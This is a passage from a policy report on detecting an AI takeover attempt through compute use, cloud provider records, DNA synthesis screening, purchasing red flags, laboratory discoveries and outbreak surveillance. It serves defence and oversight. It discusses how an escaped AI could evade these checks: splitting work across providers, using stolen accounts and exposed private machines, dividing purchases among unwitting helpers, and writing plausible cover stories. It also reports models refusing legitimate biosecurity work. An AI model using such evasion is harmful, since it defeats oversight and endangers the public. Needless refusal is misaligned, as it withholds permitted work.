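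The size of the diversion is another obstacle. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the main training run normally took 90% of the power used for AI work, and never less than 20%. A diversion of 1% is far below the range they tested, even if the AI used it for training.

These methods are best suited to detecting illicit cryptocurrency mining, which is neither training nor inference. A probe that can identify non-AI work might have flagged ROME's mining, though Gargiulo and Kulp tested only 25 non-AI programs. They also cite earlier research that detected mining from the magnetic fields around a chip.

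Scher and Thiergart think inference is hard to monitor because inspectors would have to know about all of it. They suggest keeping a model's weights inside one data centre with strong security and watching that data centre closely. For a developer worried about its own model, this seems more promising than searching the world for copies afterwards.

### What providers and identity checks can catch

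An agent that runs on a commercial model depends on the model's provider for every step. In the software used to train ROME, each request from the agent to the model contains the full history of the task. Where agents work this way, the provider receives the instructions, the plan and the results so far, and it can cut the agent off. A cloud company that only rents out chips normally sees how many the customer uses and how much power they draw, but not the text the model processes.

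One agent is hard to find among millions of customers. A provider can search for suspicious requests automatically, but this takes away some of its customers' privacy, and many legitimate security testers send requests that look like an attacker's. An agent could also spread its work over several providers, so that each would see only part of it.

Cloud companies already hold most of the data for compute accounting because they need it to bill customers. Ansari rates this as usable now, but notes that the records don't cover machines companies own and that nobody combines the records across cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that cloud companies would probably have to share information, since customers could split their work between them to stay below a limit. It proposes reports to the US government twice a year, which might reveal a long project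 but would come too late to catch someone like the LiteLLM attacker, who needed less than five hours.

Identity checks work best against an AI that pays for computing power. Like a bank, a cloud company can ask who owns and runs a new customer, and it can also ask what the chips are for. An AI could hire a person to answer, but that person would be another witness. The checks work less well against a stolen account, because its real owner has already passed them. Symantec's researchers noted that using stolen accounts keeps hijackers anonymous and avoids getting their own accounts banned.

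The United States briefly had rules of this kind under an executive order of October 2023, which required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and required reports on very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵. The 100 diverted chips in the earlier example have a thousandth of that capacity.

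The AI would also be far from reaching thresholds for training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, 2,400 chip-hours a day provide about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the AI would need almost eight years to reach that threshold, and inference would not count towards it. Lower thresholds would cover smaller thefts, but also a huge number of ordinary businesses.

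### Models on private machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider can read the requests or close the account. The only logs are those the owner keeps. The other traces are the electricity used, which an office is unlikely to notice for a single chip, and whatever an agent running on the model does to other people over the internet.

Strangers can also use some of these machines. The security company Sysdig reports that researchers have found about 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, in more than 130 countries. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

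Decoy installations are the main way to detect this kind of hijacking, and they work much better against intruders that try many machines than against those that try few. Suppose defenders add 100 decoys to the 175,000 real installations and an intruder can't tell them apart. An intruder that tries 5,000 at random has a 94% chance of hitting at least one decoy. One that tries 50 has only a 3% chance, and 50 machines could run a good number of agents.

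Those agents' abilities would depend on the models they find. Many private machines are probably too small to run the most capable models, so an escaped copy of a leading model would have trouble running on them and might have to return to large data centres, where more people are watching. An agent that can work with any model wouldn't have this problem. Keeping weights inside a secure data centre, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, can't help with models that anyone may already have downloaded.

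## Would purchases reveal an AI-assisted weapons programme?

Anyone building a weapon has to buy things, and many sellers check their customers and keep records. Suspicious purchases have been discovered months or years before the harm that followed. But nearly every customer flagged as suspicious is legitimate, and in the two best-known cases the authorities had evidence of suspicious buying and still did not stop it in time. AI would make some warning signs rarer, especially clumsy answers from buyers.

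### Why a weapons-led route needs suppliers

Unless an AI seizes existing weapons, it has to deal with people and businesses outside its control. A contract laboratory has project files and invoices, a courier has a delivery address, and a bank has the names of the payer and the recipient.

In biology, much prevention work focuses on the moment when a supplier turns a digital sequence into physical DNA or RNA. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that researchers still regard this as the main chokepoint for stopping misuse.

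An AI could place orders through an invented company, a stolen identity or a person it had persuaded. A supplier can't tell an AI's order from a person's, so purchases may reveal a weapons programme but not that an AI is behind it.

### Conversations that AI companies flag

The earliest record of such a programme may be a conversation with a chatbot. Leading AI companies use classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers for signs that a user wants help with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic switched on stronger protections of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent two months later. A classifier can block an answer, and staff may then review the account and ban its owner. OpenAI has said it may notify the police in the most serious cases.

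Students, doctors, vaccine researchers and novelists ask about the same subjects as people building weapons. In a test Anthropic researchers published in January 2025, adding classifiers raised the model's refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be 38,000 extra refusals daily, far more than staff could investigate one by one.

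False alarms also hinder people trying to prevent attacks. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help DNA suppliers check their customers. They had to exclude several models, including GPT-5, because the models so often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

These flags work best against a person who needs help from a commercial model. A misaligned AI with the relevant knowledge would not need to ask anyone, so its provider would have to find the plan in the AI's own logs. If a copy escaped, the provider could not read that copy's logs.

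### Who is the customer?

A careful DNA supplier checks a new customer's name against watchlists and confirms that the institution and email address are genuine. If the customer orders a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, staff also look for evidence that the customer has a reason to want it, such as earlier publications, and may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. They would flag a customer with no background in the field, but they would also flag a scientist who had just changed subject. An employee then decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more documents.

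Checking the customer behind each flagged order takes time and costs about £73, compared with 53p for checking the sequence, according to an estimate cited by Acelas and colleagues. In their own test, two human experts cost about $14 per customer, while the best AI model cost $1.18, including the time of a person who made the final decision. The model correctly raised or withheld flags 90.2% of the time and the experts 89.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

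The test covered only 41 customers, and one of the researchers works for a company that sells screening tools. A more important limitation here is that all the profiles came from real scientists, though some were at sanctioned institutions and some had no background in what they had supposedly ordered. The result shows how well a checker can find true information about real people, but how often it would catch an invented customer is unknown.

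The study's rules for evidence suggest how a supplier could make it harder to invent a false identity. They allowed checkers to rely on government registers and peer-reviewed publications, but not on LinkedIn profiles or personal websites. A ten-year research record is harder for an AI to fake than a convincing website, which it can produce in minutes.

### What is in the order?

The other part of synthesis screening is checking the ordered sequence, which software compares with a database of dangerous ones. Before this was routine, a supplier could easily miss an alarming order. In 2006, The Guardian bought a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA from a company that had not vetted the order properly.

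*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often legitimate orders raise a flag. The researchers ran SecureDNA, their free screening system, on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made. Over 99% passed. The system matched 0.85% to a controlled organism or a human virus, and many of those were harmless.

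Suppose one sequence in a million came from somebody building a weapon. A system with that flag rate would flag about 8,500 sequences for every dangerous one, even if it never missed. A flag is therefore a very poor reason to accuse anyone, though it is a good reason to ask the customer a question.

### Can screening keep up with AI-designed proteins?

AI tools can redesign a known toxin so that its sequence looks less like the original, which might let it pass screening software that checks for similar sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this with suppliers and the makers of screening software before making the problem public. Thousands of redesigned versions passed the screening at first. IDT, a DNA supplier that took part, quotes the researchers' conclusion that several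 screening tools, including methods major suppliers use, could not reliably detect them.

The software's makers then updated it. The updated versions flagged, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins that the researchers judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they based that judgement on computer predictions. The remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker would still have to get through the customer check and could not be sure the redesigned protein would work.

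A retest gave similar grounds for cautious optimism. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated tools on a harder version of the problem. Two did well without further changes, exceeding the standard in American rules at the time, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, who also worked on the first study, still thinks there is an urgent need for methods that work differently. One idea is to watermark designs at their source, though this would help only with designs from tools that apply a watermark. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept for AI-generated proteins, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, an article from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

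### The rules in late 2026

| | Status | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |
| European Union | Proposed law of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
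| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |

The details of the American policy come from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and those for Europe and Britain from Mehta and Hopkins. American suppliers that want to qualify must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm who their customers are, and report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, they must also keep screening records and exchanges with customers for at least eight years, so an investigator could re-examine an order that looked harmless when it arrived. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. These machines must not run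 any job that verified screening has not authorised.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 科学网 (ScienceNet), reports experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

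The largest gap is privately funded work, which accounts for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA companies have called for such a law in an open letter (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

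Two estimates of how much screening already happens worldwide seem to conflict, but they can both be right because a few large companies make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without announcing it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of one industry group, who screen voluntarily, handle 80% of the world's synthesis. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, explain that Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

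### Chemicals, equipment and exports

Controls on chemicals are older and reach further. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals of concern into three lists. Companies that make or use these chemicals above certain amounts have to declare their activities, and international inspectors can visit. Many of the chemicals also have large civilian markets, so having them is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Sellers therefore watch how customers behave. EU rules on chemicals that could be used to make explosives require businesses to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A transaction can be suspicious if, for example, the customer is unclear about the intended use or refuses to prove their identity.

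Governments can require a licence for goods that cross a border. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments, keeps lists of chemicals, biological materials and dual-use equipment that its members agree to control. American law adds a catch-all rule that requires a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows the buyer will use them for weapons of mass destruction.

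The US Commerce Department publishes a list of red flags to help exporters recognise such buyers. The table gives five of them, with a rough judgement of how much AI would help a dishonest buyer avoid raising each one.

| Published red flag | A common innocent explanation | Would AI help to hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is reluctant to say what the product is for | A trade secret | Yes, it can write a plausible answer |
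| The customer doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway | A purchasing clerk placed the order | Yes, it can study the manual |
| The customer has little or no business background | A new company | Partly, since documents are easy to write but past trade is not |
| The customer declines installation, training or maintenance | It has its own engineers | Not much, if the site is what the buyer wants to hide |
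| A freight company is listed as the final destination | The customer combines several deliveries | Not much, because the goods have to go somewhere |

An exporter who notices a red flag is supposed to ask about it and hold the sale until the answer makes sense. If doubts remain, the exporter can apply for a licence or consult the Commerce Department, which handles roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, the great majority from ordinary businesses. The first two red flags in the table are probably the easiest for a salesperson to notice, but they are also the ones AI would do most to remove.

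### What a bank can see

Banks monitor payments for patterns that don't fit the customer, such as a small consultancy suddenly paying several equipment suppliers, or a company paying an unrelated company's bill. A bank that suspects a crime files a report with the government and isn't allowed to tell the customer. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year, mostly about crimes like fraud and money laundering. Even if 100 of them had concerned weapons, that would have been only one in 46,000.

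A bank also sees the payment but rarely knows what its customer bought, while the supplier sees the goods, and neither record is strong evidence alone. Suppose that 1 flagged DNA sequence in 8,500 comes from somebody building a weapon, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that this person is 16 times as likely as other customers with flagged orders to fail a customer check, and 16 times as likely to have an unrelated company pay. If the two signs are independent, the failed check raises the probability to about 1 in 530 and the payment raises it further to about 1 in 34, which would easily justify a visit. But the DNA supplier holds the flagged order and the failed check, a bank holds the payment record, and they have no routine way to compare them.

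### Purchases that people saw and did not stop

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. A staff report for the US Senate later that year described how the group had bought chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled. These purchases looked to suppliers like one chemical company buying from another.

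Authorities had earlier opportunities to stop the group. In September 1993, Australian customs officers found hazardous chemicals in the luggage of members who had arrived with a lot of excess baggage. A court fined two of them A$1,750 each for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. In June 1994, the group used the same nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police first suspected a local man who had chemicals at home. By late 1994, officers tracing purchases had found companies linked to Aum.

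The police still did not move quickly. Forces in different prefectures held different parts of the evidence, and officials were wary of investigating a religious organisation. Japan also had no law against making the nerve agent until April 1995. When police prepared a large raid for 22 March, the group heard about it and attacked two days earlier.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a network of suppliers for his country's nuclear programme in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the early buying was public knowledge. In 1978 the British MP Frank Allaun asked in Parliament about electrical equipment that a British company was selling to Pakistan, supposedly for a textile factory. The equipment needed no export licence at the time. Britain tightened its controls, but Khan's network continued buying for another 25 years.

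Some of that delay was deliberate. The former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan, because it wanted to keep watching him. Governments did not act decisively until October 2003, when they stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The Malaysian company that made the parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

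The telling purchases are easier to pick out in hindsight, as were the warning signs before Pearl Harbor. But officials in Japan were already looking at the right people by late 1994, and governments had been watching Khan for years, so more sensitive screening would not have helped them much. Japan needed a law and someone to put the evidence together, and the governments watching Khan needed to decide when they had learned enough to act. Waiting is riskier when a weapon can spread after a single release.

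### What would AI change?

An AI could divide its buying among several helpers, so that no supplier saw the whole plan. To catch split orders, Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) argue in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* that software should judge short pieces of DNA together, both within an order and across orders. The screening system SecureDNA can keep encrypted logs that would let it connect related orders at different suppliers without revealing anyone's designs, but this works only if most suppliers join.

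Having more helpers also means more people who might talk. Suppose each has a 2% chance of becoming uneasy enough to tell the police, an employer or a bank. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 5 helpers and about 33% with 20. These helpers may not know what they are part of, which makes them less likely to worry but more willing to answer an investigator's questions.

Better cover stories are harder to counter because much of the published advice assumes that a dishonest buyer will be vague, evasive or ignorant about the product, and an AI doesn't have to be any of these. Suppliers would have to rely less on what customers write and more on what they can confirm independently, for example by phoning a university on its public number or visiting the delivery address. These checks would make buying harder for honest start-ups, which also lack a track record. An insider with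 a real laboratory job would pass most of them, with or without an AI's help.

AI may also reduce the need to recruit experts. Aum recruited science graduates, and Khan relied on engineers and businessmen he had known for years. Such people are potential informants because they can understand what they are working on. An AI that supplied the expertise itself might need only people to follow instructions, or a contract laboratory that believed it had an ordinary client. The laboratory's scientists could still notice that the work didn't fit the purpose stated in the contract, but only if they were shown enough of it.

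## What can be seen in a laboratory or after a release?

Once the supplies arrive, someone has to work with them somewhere, and neighbours, staff or inspectors may notice. Officials noticed an unlicensed laboratory in California because of a garden hose, months after other people had seen what the company kept. If a pathogen were released, clinics and sewage tests could reveal the outbreak, but only after the attack had happened.

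### A garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in the farming town of Reedley saw a hose sticking out of a hole in a warehouse wall. The building was supposed to have been empty for more than a decade. Inside, she found freezers, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of pathogens such as HIV, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

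Just over three years later, police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas and found more refrigerators and vials in the garage. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the house belonged to a company whose officers included Jia Bei Zhu, the man behind the Reedley laboratory. An AI that hired people to do laboratory work could leave the same signs, though these cases did not involve AI.

| Sign | In Reedley or Las Vegas | A common innocent explanation |
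|---|---|---|
| Work that doesn't match the stated purpose | A seller of COVID-19 tests kept mice and pathogens | The company is developing a new product |
| Missing licences | The company produced no licence for its animals or laboratory work | Late paperwork |
| Unusual power use | Someone had rewired the warehouse to run over 30 refrigerators and freezers | Cold storage for food |
| Unusual waste | A worker was told to throw dead mice into a dumpster | Cost-cutting |
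| Secrecy | Vials labelled in code; new padlocks after the officer's first visit | Trade secrets |
| Illness | A worker and his children fell ill around the time he tended the mice | An ordinary infection |

Each of these signs is weak alone. About 30 refrigerators and freezers, two of them ultra-cold, might use 100 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as three or four American homes. That would be normal for a warehouse, and it was odd only because this one was supposed to be empty. An electricity company would not have known that without the town's records.

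Outsiders had seen the company's laboratory before the officer did. In mid-2022, a customer who had bought faulty COVID-19 tests sued the company and got a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in nearby Fresno. The inspection found animals, and pathogens in juice and soda containers, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California). The company then moved to Reedley and changed its name.

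Its employees had also seen a lot. Prosecutors said Zhu hired inexperienced people who would not ask questions, including former supermarket workers and cellphone salespeople. Several employees testified that they knew misleading customers was wrong but feared losing their jobs. More witnesses therefore don't guarantee that anyone will speak up.

Officials were slow even after the discovery. The FBI closed its file about two months later because it believed the site held no weapons of mass destruction. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, arrived in May 2023 after a congressman intervened. Its staff listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels but tested none of the vials.

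The congressional investigators could not explain why Zhu had the pathogens, and reported that local officials had found a freezer labelled "Ebola". Prosecutors later said that three federal agencies, including the CDC and the FBI, had concluded that the animals and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests and posed no risk to humans. In 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraud and of lying to the Food and Drug Administration. The prosecutors' account is better supported, since it follows a longer investigation and a trial. But local officials destroyed the untested vials in 2023, so nobody can now check what was in them.

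### Two more years in a garage

The Las Vegas case took longer to come to light, although officials already knew about Zhu. Someone moved the material to the house in late 2023, according to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides from SNCTC, a counter-terrorism centre in Nevada. In April 2025, a cleaner entered the garage, which was usually locked. She told police that she and a handyman became seriously ill afterwards, according to Pezenik's *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house* (2026). She contacted the authorities in January 2026, and the search followed within weeks.

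The material was in the house for about two years, and the cleaner made her report nine months after her visit. According to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026), Reedley's city manager said that anyone searching property records online could have connected the house to the earlier laboratory. The FBI recovered 1,266 samples, and tests on the first 15 found influenza A and B.

The congressional report concluded that nobody knows how many such laboratories exist, because the United States has no system for monitoring them. More tips from the public would help, but would also bring more false alarms. In July 2026, after a report of a chemical smell, federal agents and hazardous-materials crews went to the home of an 18-year-old graduate in Irvine, California, who was doing independent cancer research. It was the second such response that year. The family's lawyer called it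 a misunderstanding over legal chemicals, as Silva reported in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (2026).

### When robots do the experiments

An AI could avoid hiring its own laboratory staff by using a cloud laboratory, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do much of the work. Fewer people would be present to notice anything, but the records would be better. Because the robots need exact instructions, the laboratory's logs can show who ordered an experiment, which samples it used, and the volumes, temperatures, times and instrument readings at each step. An investigator could reconstruct the work from these logs, which nobody could do from the coded vials in Reedley.

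However, a log may identify a tube only by its barcode. If the customer supplied the tube and lied about its contents, the log will contain the same false information. The CDC had the same problem when it relied on labels. A cloud laboratory can reduce this risk by testing the samples that customers send.

The company can also check who the customer is and ask what the experiment is for. DNA orders have a common standard for such checks, but there appears to be none for experiments, so the checks vary from company to company. A reviewer needs to see the whole experiment, because most individual steps, such as mixing two liquids or warming a plate, are common throughout biology.

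Demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI can direct experiments but still needs people in the laboratory. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. The model suggested changes, and scientists tried them and sent back the results. In a more automated project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small reactions for making a protein, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the cost of production fell by 40%. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedures.

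Amateurs might not be able to replace trained staff, even with AI help. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, so today's models might help more.

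People also have to stock, load and repair the robots in an automated laboratory, but a technician who loads unmarked tubes may learn little about what they are for. The company that holds the logs would probably be a better source of warning than the laboratory's staff.

### How an unknown pathogen comes to light

If nobody noticed the laboratory and someone released a pathogen, the next sign would be sick people. Most clinical tests look for a particular pathogen, as Cooke explains in *Preparing for the unknown*, so a patient with a new disease may test negative for everything. A doctor may not find that suspicious until several patients have the same strange illness. A new strain of mpox spread for four months before anyone identified it, according to SecureBio's *Metagenomics*.

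In metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory reads billions of fragments of genetic material from a sample, and software compares them with known organisms, so nobody has to guess beforehand what to look for. The sample can come from sewage, which pools material from everyone in an area, including people who never see a doctor.

Sewage monitoring already works for some known diseases. Lungfish (2026), a group that shares its data with health departments, detected measles in sewage from two American states before anyone had reported a case there. CASPER, an American network of sewage-sequencing laboratories, once detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio Detection (2026), which helps run CASPER, cautions that nobody knows how many cases the network missed.

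A virus that nobody has seen before is harder to recognise. SecureBio Detection, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, built software to find signs that someone has engineered a known virus. The software raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of fragments. Staff quickly dismissed 13 as mistakes, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. Laboratories routinely use such sequences, so even a correct alert can have an innocent cause.

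The team's best guess was that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before 0.2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. In a city of a million, that is 2,000 people. The estimate makes several assumptions:

- The virus has detectable signs of engineering.
- Infected people shed about as much of it into sewage as they do of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.
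- The outbreak is in a place where someone sequences the sewage.

If people shed the virus as they shed influenza A, the figure could be nearer 2%, or 20,000 people. The 0.2% estimate dates from 2024, and the network has grown since, so it might now do better in the places it covers. But nobody has tested it against a real engineered outbreak.

### What a week's delay costs

Results also take time. CASPER's fastest detection as of March 2026 took seven days from collecting the sample to telling local health officials. SecureBio Detection hopes to reduce this to five days and eventually, with much more money, to three. In a growing outbreak, the number of people infected by the time officials hear is:

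infections when officials hear = infections when sampled × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The table assumes that 2,000 people have caught the virus when someone collects the sample that reveals it.

| Delay | Cases double every 3 days | Cases double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4,000 | 2,700 |
| 5 days | 6,300 | 3,300 |
| 7 days | 10,100 | 4,000 |

With a doubling time of three days, roughly that of COVID-19 in many cities in early 2020, a week's delay multiplies infections by five. Ten times as much sequencing would lower the threshold from about 0.2% to 0.02%, or from 2,000 people to 200. At that rate, an outbreak takes about ten days to grow from 200 people to 2,000, so the extra sequencing would gain about ten days. Cutting the delay from seven days to three would gain four.

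Neither improvement helps in a city that nobody monitors. Testing sewage from aircraft is one way to cover more places, because the passengers have just been elsewhere. SecureBio Detection once found mumps virus in sewage downstream from an international airport. The virus matched a vaccine used outside the United States, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller.

Airport sampling works better for some diseases than others. Air samplers at four American airports detected SARS-CoV-2 in 98.3% of samples and influenza A in 17.2%, according to *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026). The influenza results rose and fell with national cases, but the SARS-CoV-2 results did not show a significant relationship with the other measures. Because SARS-CoV-2 was in almost every sample, detecting it gives little information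 about whether anything has changed.

Britain is also expanding its programme. The UK Health Security Agency has looked for polio in English sewage for four years and now has £3 million to extend the work to many other pathogens, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026).

### Why an outbreak comes too late as a warning

All of these systems detect infections, so they can't warn of an attack before someone releases the pathogen. They can still limit the damage, because officials who learn of an outbreak sooner can isolate patients and start work on tests and vaccines. They would not help against an AI that only threatened a release, since a stored pathogen hasn't infected anyone.

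A deliberate outbreak may not look like an attack, even when it is well documented. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious group in Oregon put salmonella on restaurant salad bars and made more than 700 people ill. Health officials investigated at once but suspected poor hygiene among food workers. They learned the true cause about a year later, when the group's leader accused former members of the poisoning.

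An accident can reveal a programme before anyone uses the weapon. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause for years. In the early 1990s, researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

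### Nuclear, chemical and drone programmes

A biological laboratory can fit in a garage. Other weapons programmes leave different traces, and some are much harder to hide.

| Weapon | What the site may reveal | What follows its use |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Little from outside; waste or sick workers | Illness after days or weeks, which may look natural |
| Chemical | Smells, damaged plants, chemical residue, injuries | Casualties within minutes or hours |
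| Nuclear | Large plants, heavy power use, radioactive particles | An explosion that instruments detect around the world |
| Drones | An ordinary electronics workshop; test flights | Immediate, visible damage |

Nuclear programmes offer the most time for detection, because producing the material usually takes years and large facilities that satellites can photograph. People nearby can also notice chemical production. In July 1994, residents near a compound belonging to Aum Shinrikyo, the group that later attacked the Tokyo subway, complained of a foul smell. Police tests of soil from the area found a chemical left behind when the nerve agent sarin is made or breaks down, and a national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995, 11 weeks before the subway attack.

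Drones may give the least warning, because their parts and the workshops where they are built have many ordinary uses. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had hidden in trucks and launched from nearby. Ukraine says it prepared for about 18 months, partly inside Russia.

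## Would the signs show which route an AI was taking?

The signs would often show that something was wrong before they showed which route an AI was taking, because almost any plan needs money, identities, helpers or computing power, and the activities specific to one route tend to come later. In the best-documented case of an AI mixing routes, it combined hacking with deception, and most of the people who noticed saw only one part of it.

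### A sign can answer one question and not the other

Anyone who finds a warning sign has to judge whether anything is wrong and, if so, which route the AI is taking. Good evidence on one question may be no help with the other.

Suppose agents use false identities in 90% of takeover attempts, whatever the route, and 5% of harmless agents use them too. By Bayes' rule, discovering a false identity multiplies the odds of a takeover attempt by 18. It doesn't change the relative odds of the three routes, because false identities are equally common in all of them.

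A flagged DNA order, by contrast, is weak evidence that anything is wrong, because nearly all such orders come from legitimate customers. But if a company already knew that one of its agents had escaped, an order from that agent would make its route much clearer. If half of weapons-led attempts and 1% of the others included an order like this, seeing one would multiply the odds of the weapons-led route by 50.

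The table marks each sign as typical (likely in most attempts by that route), possible (likely in some) or unlikely. The marks under "Human causes" show how easily ordinary human activity produces the same sign. All the marks are judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover attempt to check them against.

| Sign | Persuasion-led | Cyber-led | Weapons-led | Human causes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
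| Money from a hidden source | Typical | Possible | Typical | Typical | Campaigns and materials cost money, but an intruder can steal what it needs. Fraudsters hide money too |
| False identities | Typical | Typical | Typical | Typical | Platforms, cloud companies and suppliers all ask who a customer is. Criminals lie to them every day |
| Helpers who don't know who employs them | Typical | Possible | Typical | Possible | Campaigns and laboratories need people, but software can do most of an intrusion. Some human employers also hide |
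| Unexplained use of compute | Possible | Typical | Possible | Typical | Extra copies are most useful for breaking into systems. Criminals steal compute to mine cryptocurrency |
| Accounts that all push one claim | Typical | Possible | Unlikely | Typical | An intruder may use a few to win trust, but a secret buyer avoids attention. Activists coordinate openly |
| A chatbot that starts to favour one side | Typical | Unlikely | Unlikely | Typical | It helps only if the plan depends on opinion. A routine model update can have the same effect |
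| Misused credentials | Possible | Typical | Possible | Typical | Hijacked accounts can spread messages, and seizing existing weapons may start with an intrusion. Most hackers are people |
| Large unexplained data transfers | Unlikely | Typical | Unlikely | Typical | An escaping AI has to move its weights. Backups look similar |
| A flagged DNA order | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Typical | Only biological weapons need DNA. Researchers order similar sequences |
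| Laboratory work that doesn't fit its stated purpose | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Drones and seized weapons need no laboratory. Companies also change their plans |

None of the first four signs is unlikely on any route, so none of them can rule a route out. The last two are only "possible" for weapons, but they are unlikely for persuasion and cyberattack, so they distinguish weapons well from the other routes.

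### Why the early signs are shared

The first four signs come from preparations that are much the same whatever the plan. An AI outside its developer's control has to keep running, pay for things and deal with people under some name. A payment to a cloud company might be for software that runs fake accounts, copies of the AI that search for security flaws, or a program that designs proteins. The cloud company would see the same customer in each case, and someone hired to open a bank account would know even less.

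Shared signs can still lead investigators to more specific ones. A false identity comes with an email address, a phone number and perhaps a payment card, and any of these may turn up in another company's records. If the card that paid for the cloud account also paid for thousands of social media advertisements, persuasion becomes a more likely route, while a payment for a laboratory freezer would make weapons more likely.

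A chatbot that already talks to millions of people could start persuading them without spending money or inventing identities. The absence of these usual preparations would be a clue that the AI was using persuasion.

### When silence is evidence

Suppose a large unexplained data transfer would appear in 80% of cyber-led attempts and 20% of persuasion-led ones. If investigators look for such a transfer and find none, the odds shift towards persuasion by a factor of four, because the transfer would be absent from 80% of persuasion-led attempts but only 20% of cyber-led ones. Investigators who had thought a cyber-led attempt three times as likely as a persuasion-led one would now favour persuasion by 4 to 3.

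This works only if someone was looking. The table shows how quickly silence loses its value when watchers would miss some of the transfers.

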